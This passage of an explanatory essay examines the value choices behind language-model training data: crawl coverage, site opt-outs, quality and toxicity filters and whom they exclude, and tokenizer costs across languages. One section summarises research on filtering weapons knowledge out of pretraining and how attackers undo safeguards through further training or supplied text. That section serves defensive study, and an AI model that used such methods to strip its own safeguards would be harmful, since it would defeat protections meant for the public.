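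The archive is, however, about as English as the web people use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared a billion tokens from a September 2025 crawl with the million sites that users of Google's Chrome browser visit most. The crawl had less pornography and more German, but otherwise the mix of languages and subjects was similar, and half of the popular sites were mainly in English too. Common Crawl therefore looks roughly right when compared with Chrome traffic, but badly wrong when compared with the number of people who speak each language. Developers can't determine by measurement which of these a training collection should match.

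No developer can take the whole web, though some would rather take everything than choose sources. Common Crawl's director calls the web "practically infinite" and says the monthly crawl stops where it does because lower-ranked pages contain more junk. A developer who uses the whole crawl therefore gets the top of a ranking that Common Crawl picked. The director still opposes removing pages from the archive, and thinks people should deal with a model's problems where they use it. Leaving the crawl alone does prevent a developer from favouring pet causes page by page, and researchers who study hate speech need an archive that contains some.

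Using a web crawl unweighted is also a choice. It gives publishers influence in proportion to how much text they put online, so a shop with 10,000 product pages counts a thousand times as much as a village history society with ten pages of the same length. A developer could instead weight each site equally, or each language by its number of speakers, which would give other people more influence.

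### Books, news and conversations

Since 2020 most developers have combined crawled pages with smaller sources that they consider especially good, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and books. Books are the most contested of these. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes the history of BookCorpus, which academic researchers assembled for a model that compares sentences. Google and others reused it, Google to train BERT, an influential early language model. Critics later pointed to problematic content and likely copyright violations, and the creators stopped distributing it, but copies still circulate. The Pile, an open dataset that Meta used for its first LLaMA model, went offline after a copyright complaint about one component, a book collection called Books3, but people still use it too. A developer who wants to avoid such disputes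 can pay for licences, or use only books old enough to be out of copyright and accept the language and attitudes of their time.

Access to news increasingly depends on money. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but refuse others, which they attribute to licensing agreements. A university or small company that follows the newspapers' crawling rules has to do without their articles.

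Companies that run a chatbot can also train on what users type into it and what it fetches for them. OpenAI has one crawler that gathers training data (GPTBot) and another that opens pages when a user asks (ChatGPT-User). Among the million most-visited sites, 10.6% block GPTBot but only 6.5% block ChatGPT-User. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trained on conversations without checking them, an article behind a GPTBot block could still enter the training data through a chat, though they did not observe a case of this.

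Developers can also have an earlier model generate training text to their specifications. This is cheap, but the new model may learn the earlier model's tendencies from that text.

### Who refuses, and who decides to refuse

Site owners refuse crawlers mostly through robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore this file, but tests in 2025 found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl's crawlers obeyed it. EU copyright law gives such refusals legal weight if they are machine-readable.

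The newest count comes from Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, who checked 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had looked at the most popular sites a year earlier, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites. The shares differ enormously with the kind of site:

| Sites | Date | Counted as refusing | Share |
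|---|---|---|---|
| German sites known to Common Crawl (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% |
| Czech sites known to Common Crawl (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 3.82% |
| Random sample of Slovak sites (Lawenda) | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 4.30% |
| Million most-visited sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | August/September 2025 | Blocks GPTBot | 10.6% |
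| Thousand most-visited sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | August/September 2025 | Blocks GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Misinformation sites (*Is Misinformation More Open?*) | May 2025 | Blocks at least one AI crawler | 9.1% |
| Reputable news sites (*Is Misinformation More Open?*) | May 2025 | Blocks at least one AI crawler | 60.0% |

Few websites block AI crawlers, but blocking is common among the sites whose text developers most want. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. Of the outlets it rates high for factual reporting, 55.4% block GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low. In FineWeb, a widely used English selection from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 data to 0.26% in 2025 data. Blocking probably contributed to the fall, but a comparison of two dates can't rule out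 other causes.

An opt-out from AI training often does not reflect a decision by the site's owner. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones to default settings, nearly all of them set by Shoptet, a company whose software runs online shops. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet added the opt-out line to its customers' sites in one update in August or September 2026. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. Across the companies studied, opt-outs that are on by default appear on 60% to 95% of customers' sites, while those that owners must switch on appear on at most 2.1%. Shop owners who left the default on may well agree with it, but nobody has asked them.

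Estimates of how many sites opt out also depend on how researchers count them. Sites that block Common Crawl seldom appear in lists made from its archive. Lawenda drew a random sample from the Slovak registry, which publishes all its domains, and showed that the Common Crawl list misses about a third of the country's opt-outs.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested how much performance models lose when developers respect websites' refusals of AI crawlers. The researchers took an educational selection of FineWeb and excluded every page whose site refused AI crawlers in January 2025, removing 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full text averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the reduced text averaged 42.8%. When they also excluded 1,158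 news publishers, the average was 42.6%. The model trained on the reduced text did worse on facts from tables and lists and at resisting deliberately falsified claims, and a further experiment found a gap in medical knowledge.

These models were too small to settle the question. They all scored about 32% on one multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%, so any difference between them would have been hard to see. Fan and colleagues also found that much of the refused text remained in the data. The share of documents with a long passage in common with the New York Times fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished its articles, and a refusal in robots.txt doesn't cover copies at other addresses.

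### Training data as an archive

Archivists have long faced a version of this problem. They can't keep every document, so they appraise them, judging which are worth preserving. Historians studying marginalised groups found that earlier appraisals had preserved few records of those groups, and archivists began to write about the "silences" in their collections. Desai and colleagues argue that pretraining datasets are informal archives and that their makers hold the same kind of power, but usually don't record, as archivists do, where each item came from and why others were left out.

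WebText, the dataset behind OpenAI's GPT-2, shows how few people it can take to set a default. OpenAI collected pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had a score of at least three, so Reddit's users unknowingly judged which pages GPT-2 would learn from. OpenAI never released WebText, but others rebuilt it, and a version went into The Pile, which developers used to train models without ever considering whether Reddit's users were the right judges. Datasets can also last a long time. C4, a popular dataset that Google selected from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019, has been copied so widely that it may remain available after some of its pages have disappeared from the web.

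The comparison between training data and archives fits how material is selected better than how it is used. A historian can see from a catalogue that an archive holds no letters from servants, but a chatbot gives a fluent answer about servants whether or not its training data included any. Records of what was included therefore matter more for training data than for archives, and Desai and colleagues ask for better documentation and search tools. They also want the people whose language is affected to help set the selection criteria, though they warn that this can add unpaid work for groups that are already marginalised. Their argument about how selection affects models is less developed. They note that dataset makers have little evidence about the effects of their choices and call for studies of them.

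### Two attempts to do it deliberately

BigScience, a research workshop with more than a thousand participants that began in May 2021, tried to involve people in choosing its training data. Its members wrote an ethical charter that named diversity, inclusivity and responsibility among their values, and then built a 1.6-terabyte collection meant to reflect those values. The collection covers 46 human languages (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, 2023). The project started with eight of the world's largest languages and let any three fluent speakers add another if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. Participants selected 62% of the text this way. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model trained on this collection, reports that the organisers asked for explicit permission to use sources where they could, for example from Le Monde.

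The other 38% came from Common Crawl. The project used the crawl because the participants' own sources fell about a third short of what the planned model needed, and because leaving it out would have made the model hard to compare with others. Laurençon and colleagues admit that using it is in tension with the values of consent and privacy. It is nearly impossible to find the people who wrote the crawled pages and ask their permission, and the project removed only some kinds of personal information. Even the participants' choices depended on the crawler. They picked 614 websites but retrieved the pages from Common Crawl's archive, which had nothing from 48 of them. Languages were also represented unevenly. The data included 485 gigabytes of English but only 170 kilobytes, about the length of a novella, of Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa.

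*Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022) proposed an organisation in which rights-holders and other affected groups would take part in decisions about BigScience's data, but the workshop ran out of time to set it up fully. Because the organisers respected the sources' terms, they could openly distribute only 223 of the 498 components, which made the collection harder to inspect.

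The developers of Apertus, a family of models that Swiss universities released in September 2025, gave priority to website owners' refusals. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to everything crawled since 2013, whereas developers who respect robots.txt usually apply the version in force at the time of the crawl. A newspaper that first objected in 2024 therefore also had its older articles removed. The filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. The loss seems modest, and experiments by Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, suggest that the models mainly lost some specialist knowledge, especially in medicine.

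The Apertus project also gave up BigScience's way of choosing sources. Apertus covers the 1,811 languages in an existing web collection, without requiring a group of speakers to vouch for each one. Its final stage of pretraining includes some instructions and answers written by other models, whereas BigScience wanted text written by humans. Apertus uses only computer code under permissive licences, which let people reuse it with few conditions. It deliberately excludes code under the GPL, a licence that obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. BigScience ended up with only GPL code because of a bug.

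Apertus's developers honoured site owners' refusals but didn't ask for permission. They checked the million largest English domains and the million largest others, and where they found no robots.txt, they treated the text as free to use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found such a file on only 55.6% of the most-visited sites, so this rule covers a large part of the web. If the developers had treated owners who stated no preference as having refused, they would probably have had very little text, because few owners change a setting that someone else has chosen for them.

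## Filtering for quality and harm

Developers throw away most of what a crawler collects. Filtering cut Google's C4 dataset from 1.1 billion English pages with 1.4 trillion tokens to 365 million pages with 156 billion tokens, about a ninth of the text. Few people would want to keep everything, since much of the web consists of repeated privacy notices, stray code and pornography. But filtering pages by program requires someone to define what a good page looks like. Developers have done this with rules, collections of exemplary text, and written instructions to another language model.

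### Rules and word lists

C4's filter drops every line that has fewer than three words or doesn't end in a punctuation mark. It discards pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and pages that a language detector rates less than 99% likely to be English. It also discards any page with even one word from a public file called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

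The rules about punctuation and placeholder text mostly remove junk, but using the word list was a value choice. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that the list's compilers made it to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. A false alarm there does almost no harm, because users can still type the word. In C4, a false alarm removes a whole page of text, so the harm of false alarms relative to misses is very different in the two uses.

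Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without this step. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages and about 42 billion of 198 billion tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430, probably in part because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

The researchers then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, the names of sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on removed pages. In a sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

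The differences between dialects were larger. A statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. One likely reason is that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The dialect labels are rough because the model was trained on tweets, not web pages. The list accounts for only part of the imbalance. African American English makes up 0.07% of C4's pages, and these figures imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list.

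An auditor can read this filter's definition of a bad page in a few minutes, but cannot tell from it that the filter will remove two fifths of the pages in one dialect. To learn that, someone has to run the filter and examine the discarded pages, which developers seldom publish.

### Resemblance to a reference collection

For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference texts it considered good (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts) from random Common Crawl pages. The classifier uses the same formula as the harm filter described at the start, with the words and short phrases on a page as its features. People chose this kind of feature, but training set the weights, and nobody stated what made the reference texts good. A page scores well if its wording is closer to the reference texts than to the average web page.

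OpenAI did not simply cut off all pages below a certain score. For a page with score s, between 0 and 1, the program drew a random number X from a Pareto distribution, which yields many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if X was greater than 1 − s. With OpenAI's setting, the probability that X exceeds a number t is 1/(1 + t)⁹, so

P(keep) = 1/(2 − s)⁹

The filter kept 42% of pages that scored 0.9, 2.6% of pages that scored 0.5, and one in 512 pages that scored 0. It kept some low-scoring pages in order to include text unlike the references, and the exponent determined how many. With an exponent of 3 instead of 9, it would have kept 30% of pages that scored 0.5, and GPT-3 would have learned from much more of the kinds of writing that are rare in encyclopedias and books.

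In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) investigated whose writing such a filter removes. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, published between 2010 and 2019, and scored each one with a version of the GPT-3 classifier they had rebuilt from its published description. They then matched 968 of the schools with census and education statistics, and estimated how each characteristic relates to a school's average score when the others are held constant.

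The average rises by about one percentage point if the urban share of the county's population is 14 points higher, if the share of adults with degrees is 17 points higher, if home values double, or if the school has four times as many students. These effects add up. For example, the estimates put the average about 13 points higher for a city school with 2,000 students, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $500,000, than for a school with 250 students in an entirely rural county, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $125,000. GPT-3's rule would keep an article that scored 0.33 about twice as often as one that scored 0.20.

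All the characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor predictor of any particular newspaper's score. The schools were also not a random sample, because they all used the same website template. The subject of an article matters more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points.

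The scores also agreed poorly with other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as high as articles from reliable ones. The scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with examiners' marks on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored far above essays on any other question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues concede that prizes and examiners have biases too, and conclude that no collection of text suits every purpose.

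Changing the reference texts changes whose pages score well. For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues found 10.3 million websites with a page where the owner describes themselves or their organisation. They extracted topics, occupations and places from these descriptions, and ran ten filters over one other page from each site. For most of the filters, they measured the effects of keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages and of removing the bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, it would keep about 10% of each occupation's pages in the first case and remove about 10% in the second.

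| Reference texts | Occupation or role kept most often | Occupation or role removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links (as for GPT-3) | Correspondent (38%) | Home inspector (33%) |
| Reddit links only | Game developer (43%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent (32%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Wikipedia only | Laureate (35%) | Wedding planner (21%) |

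Home inspectors may write well, but they write about houses, which few reference texts cover. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on all these filters, though the relationship was weak. Individuals generally scored higher than organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. They also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output.

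What counts as quality also depends on how a filter compares pages with its reference text. One filter was a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia, and another measured how predictable a page is to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. Their scores for the 50 topics in the study had a correlation of only 0.38.

Even the programs that select English pages treat English speakers differently by region. One of them, CLD2, removed pages from eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages did mix languages or include a translation, but on others the program misidentified the names of products, people and places as a foreign language. All four language detectors still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after controls for topic and length.

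Image datasets have a similar problem. A common filter keeps a picture only if CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, scores it highly as a match for its caption. Lucy and colleagues cite an audit that found this filter more likely to exclude data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men.

### Criteria written in a prompt

A developer can also describe good text in words and have a language model apply the description. The company Hugging Face did this in 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. In a prompt, its staff asked Meta's Llama 3 to give each page up to five points for its value in school teaching. Scoring all of FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so Llama scored fewer than half a million pages, and the staff trained a small classifier to predict the scores. They kept the pages it gave at least three points, less than a tenth of the text.

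The definition of "good" text is now a few sentences of English in a prompt, which anyone can read and dispute. A critic can see that a lesson on photosynthesis will score higher than a gossip column, and can ask whether a chatbot for the general public should learn mainly from lessons. Critics could not do this with GPT-3's filter, because its makers never had to put their criterion into words.

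The prompt only partly determines which pages FineWeb-Edu keeps. People chose the criterion and the cut-off, but Llama's training determined which pages count as educational in practice, and the small classifier learned to approximate Llama's scores. If Llama underrates explanations written in dialect, FineWeb-Edu has inherited that tendency, and reading the prompt would not reveal it.

### Harm filters and pictures of women

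People who build filters for harm start by choosing what to remove. OpenAI has described how it built filters to remove graphic violence and sexual content from the training data of DALL·E 2, an image generator that learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. For each category, its staff wrote a specification, collected a few hundred pictures that fitted it and a few hundred that did not, and trained a classifier. They then improved the classifier by having people label more pictures. To reduce false alarms, they chose pictures that it had flagged. To find harmful pictures that it missed, they trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful pictures these versions tended to overlook, and chose similar ones from the full collection.

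When setting the thresholds, OpenAI prioritized removing all the bad pictures over keeping all the good ones, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke none of OpenAI's rules. Few developers have explained so openly how they weighed keeping bad pictures against losing good ones. But under this reasoning, every wrongly removed picture counts the same, regardless of whose it is.

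OpenAI tested the filters by training two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The copy trained on filtered data produced less explicit content, as intended. However, for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only men, while the other copy produced more men than women. Nobody had chosen or expected this change. OpenAI suggests it happened because pictures of women online are more often sexualised, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

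To measure the effect more broadly, the staff counted words in the captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which lowers the ratio of "woman" to "man" by only about 9%. That seems mild compared with what happened to the chief executives, so a word count over a whole dataset can evidently understate the effect on a particular kind of picture.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training, without putting any removed ones back. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If there are 100 of each and the filter removes 50 cats and 75 dogs, cats make up two thirds of the remaining 75 photos, so a model trained on them will produce too many cats. Multiplying the loss on every dog photo by 2 restores the balance, because it has the same effect as showing each one twice.

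Real pictures don't come sorted into cats and dogs, so OpenAI needed weights that it could compute for any picture x. It mixed equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained another classifier to guess which dataset each came from. The weight is then

weight(x) = P(unfiltered|x) / P(filtered|x)

In the example, dogs are 1/2 of the unfiltered photos and 1/3 of the filtered ones. The probability that a dog photo comes from the unfiltered set is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5, and its weight is (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. For cats, with shares of 1/2 and 2/3, the probability is 3/7 and the weight is 0.75. Each dog photo counts twice as much as each cat photo, which makes up for the filtered set having twice as many cats as dogs.

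OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude. Every picture in the filtered dataset has passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. A crude one responds to broad categories, such as dogs, that filtering has made rarer.

After the reweighting, one of the two words was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and the other 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's account is inconsistent about which was which.) On the prompts that had caused trouble, the model's pictures were also much closer to those of the unfiltered model. OpenAI aimed only to match the unfiltered model, and left the biases of the original dataset for separate work. The unfiltered model already produced more male chief executives than female ones, so matching it left that tendency in place.

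For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more training data and reduced the bias against producing pictures of women. OpenAI also relied on later safeguards, including a classifier that checks each finished picture. In early trials, the people in DALL·E 3's pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI then had ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to specify a wider range of people, so this rewriting also influenced who appeared.

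Filters for harmful text tend to remove mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl from August 2024 and counted mentions of people whose gender and origin were recorded in the public database Wikidata. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of each group's mentions, but usually more for women than for men. These removals are not all mistakes, since the most common occupation among the Western women affected was pornographic actor.

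Quality filters had the opposite effect. One that used text linked from Reddit as its reference for quality removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. It was also a poor substitute for a harm filter, because it kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with each other. One flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged.

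### Do filters make better models?

The main defence of quality filters is that they improve the model. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing one aspect of the data at a time. They scored quality with a classifier Google had used for PaLM, which took Wikipedia, books and a few websites as examples of high-quality text. They scored toxicity with Perspective, a tool trained on people's ratings of online comments. For the experiments below, they started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list. They measured how well each model answered questions from many fields, compared with a model trained on all the text.

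| Pages removed | Data left | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, light filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, moderate filter | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic, strict filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

Training on less text usually makes a model worse, but the model trained after the quality filter removed more than half the data still did slightly better than the one trained on all of it. This is good evidence that such filters do more than reflect their makers' taste. A developer who refused on principle to filter would give users a weaker model.

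An experiment like this can show which filter gives the highest score on a set of tests, but someone has to choose the tests. The light quality filter improved answers to biomedical and academic questions by about 6% and worsened answers to questions about books by 2.2%. With the strict filter, the loss on books grew to 6.7%. So whether the average goes up depends on how many questions of each kind the test set contains. None of the tests measured how well a model serves people who write like the rural students in the newspaper study, so a filter could remove much of their writing without visibly changing the average. Using a filter would not be a value choice if it helped with every task and every group of users, but a higher average alone doesn't show that it does.

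Toxicity filters involve a more direct conflict. As Longpre and colleagues removed more of the toxic text, the model produced less of it but became worse at recognising it, even after further training on labelled examples. The model that recognised toxic text best was trained on data with the *least* toxic pages removed. A company building a chatbot for children and a company building a tool for moderators would therefore want opposite filters. The quality filters made models better at recognising toxic text but also more likely to produce it. In these datasets, documents with higher toxicity scores also tended to have higher quality scores, perhaps because books contain careful prose as well as swearing and sex.

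These were small models from 2023, without the post-training that now teaches a chatbot to avoid abusive language while still recognising it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and conclude that developers have largely turned from filtering to post-training to reduce harm, and now publish less about the filters they do use.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers sometimes want a model to lack certain knowledge. If a company lets people download a model's parameters, it can't recall the copies, and anyone can train them further. Earlier methods suppressed dangerous knowledge after pretraining, but attackers could consistently undo them with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether a model never trained on text about a subject would be harder to tamper with.

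They chose biological weapons as the subject and measured related but harmless knowledge, such as laboratory techniques and facts about viruses. Their filter combined several of the methods above. Llama 3.3 extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents to make a word list. The filter kept pages with too few of these terms, more than 91% of the total, without further checks. The rest went to a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents, some labelled by experts. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every page the word list had flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

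The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Always picking the longest answer on the standard four-choice test gets 46% right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the choices never appear side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

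The filtered models also withstood much more tampering than models with earlier safeguards, and still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science. The main rival method, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces usable internal representations. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect what the filtered models knew about the subject.

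Filtered models could still use the removed knowledge when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it would if they could search the web. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because they learned enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

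In a similar experiment reported in August 2025, Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy relative to chance on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, and its useful abilities held up. Developers can try the same method on any subject a classifier can recognise, including writing about AI.

The finding that unrelated abilities survive filtering doesn't show whether related ones do. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college biology to represent harmless knowledge worth keeping, and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the material the filter targets. Any loss of related knowledge would most affect people such as vaccine researchers and doctors treating unusual infections, while the filter would benefit anyone an attacker might otherwise have harmed.

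A company that runs its model on its own servers can reduce this conflict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database that the model can access only when answering trusted users. The researcher and the doctor could then get their answers, if the company decided to trust them.

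## Splitting text into tokens

Before a model can learn from the filtered text, the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The vocabulary has a limited size, so a token that serves one language takes the place of one that could have served another. Developers usually keep the same tokenizer for every later version of the model.

### How byte-pair encoding fills the vocabulary

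Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which began as a way to compress files. A program builds the vocabulary from a sample of text in four steps:

1. Split the text into words and the words into bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented Latin letter is one byte, and at the start every byte is a token.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add that token to the vocabulary.
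4. Return to step 2 until the vocabulary is full.

The program records the merges in order and later splits new text by applying them in the same order.

Suppose the sample contains 100 English words, "milk" 60 times and "water" 40 times, and ten Swahili words, "maziwa" (milk) six times and "maji" (water) four times. The vocabulary has room for seven merges. The pairs m–i, i–l and l–k each occur 60 times, so the first three merges build "milk". The next most frequent pair is w–a, which occurs 40 times in "water" and six times in "maziwa". Three more merges complete "water" and fill the vocabulary. The pair m–a, the most frequent one found only in Swahili, occurs ten times and would have been the eighth merge.

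The two English words now take one token each, while the two Swahili words take nine in total: m, a, z, i, wa and m, a, j, i. The only merged token in the Swahili words is "wa", which was merged only because "water" contains the same two letters.

### Decisions before the counting starts

Developers choose the text a tokenizer learns from, and many keep each language's share the same as on the web. In *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) sampled a million sentences this way from a web collection in 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, and got 604,793 sentences in English and 236 in Lao.

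They also choose the vocabulary size, which is roughly 100,000 to 260,000 tokens in current models. In the example, six more merges would have given both Swahili words their own tokens. But every token needs its own parameters in the model, and many of the added tokens also go to the dominant language. Google's Gemma 2 has one of the largest vocabularies, and six of its tokens are variants of the word "hello", as Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) point out in *MoTo*.

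Developers also choose how to prepare the text. Merges can't cross the boundaries drawn in step 1, so the rule for splitting text into words limits which tokens are possible. Many tokenizers still use versions of a rule from GPT-2 that cuts English contractions at the apostrophe, turning "don't" into "don" and "'t". Altıntaş and Raffel show that the same rule cuts the Turkish "Türkiye'de" ("in Turkey") into "Türkiye", "'d" and "e", which breaks up the suffix "-de". Developers can also normalise the text, because computers can often store the same visible character in several ways. One common method of unifying these versions also erases distinctions that carry meaning in Arabic, Farsi and Japanese.

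Even when tokenizers are trained on the same amount of text in every language, some languages need many more tokens than others for the same content. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, found this after training about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. The gaps remained when vocabulary size was also the same, partly because languages differ in how often they put spaces between words. They shrank when the researchers let tokens span spaces or chose a suitable vocabulary size for each language.

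Many developers make none of these decisions, because they reuse someone else's tokenizer. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Apertus, a Swiss model family built for 1,811 languages, uses the same tokenizer as Mistral Large 3, a French company's commercial model.

### The token premium

The token premium of a language L is the number of tokens it needs for some content, relative to English:

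premium(L) = tokens for a text in L / tokens for the same text in English

In the example, Swahili has a premium of 9/2 = 4.5. Most companies that sell access to a model charge by the token, so a user who writes in a language with a premium of 2 pays twice as much for the same exchange. The answer also takes about twice as long to appear, because the model produces one token at a time. The model's context window, which limits how much text it can take into account at once, holds half as much content.

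*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same content could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Lee and colleagues cite that study's token premiums for GPT-4's tokenizer as 1.9 for Chinese, 2.5 for Vietnamese and 11.7 for Burmese. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia et al., 2023) examined commercial services in 22 languages and showed that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (Teklehaymanot and Nejdl, 2025) tested GPT-4's tokenizer on more than 200 languages and found that sentences took an average of 357 tokens in the Burmese script and 50 in the Latin script.

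Newer tokenizers have reduced some of these premiums. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, translated 120 short texts about fixing errors in Python programs and compared the tokenizers of three models:

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 |
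| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 |

OpenAI still used GPT-4o's tokenizer for GPT-5.4 in 2026. With this tokenizer, a 128,000-token window holds only as much Bengali text as would take about 82,000 tokens in English. Python's error names were left in English in the texts, which lowers the figures. For the items written mostly in Bengali script, the premium was between 1.8 and 2.1. Yoruba has the highest premium in the GPT-4o column even though it uses the Latin alphabet, probably because its tone marks and dotted letters are rare in the tokenizer's training text.

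*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measures tokens per word in 20 African languages, but the same sentence can have more words in one language than in another. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Zulu takes 2.26 times as many tokens per word as English. If ten English words become six Zulu ones, the Zulu text takes only about 1.4 times as many tokens. Somide's ratios are still sound for comparing tokenizers on one language, since the number of words stays the same. For Amharic, the ratio is 7.4 with GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.5 with Gemma 4's, so most of the extra tokens Amharic takes on GPT-5 come from OpenAI's choices and not from the language. For text in N'Ko, a West African alphabet, the ratio is close to 9 with both.

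### Total compression or the worst-off language

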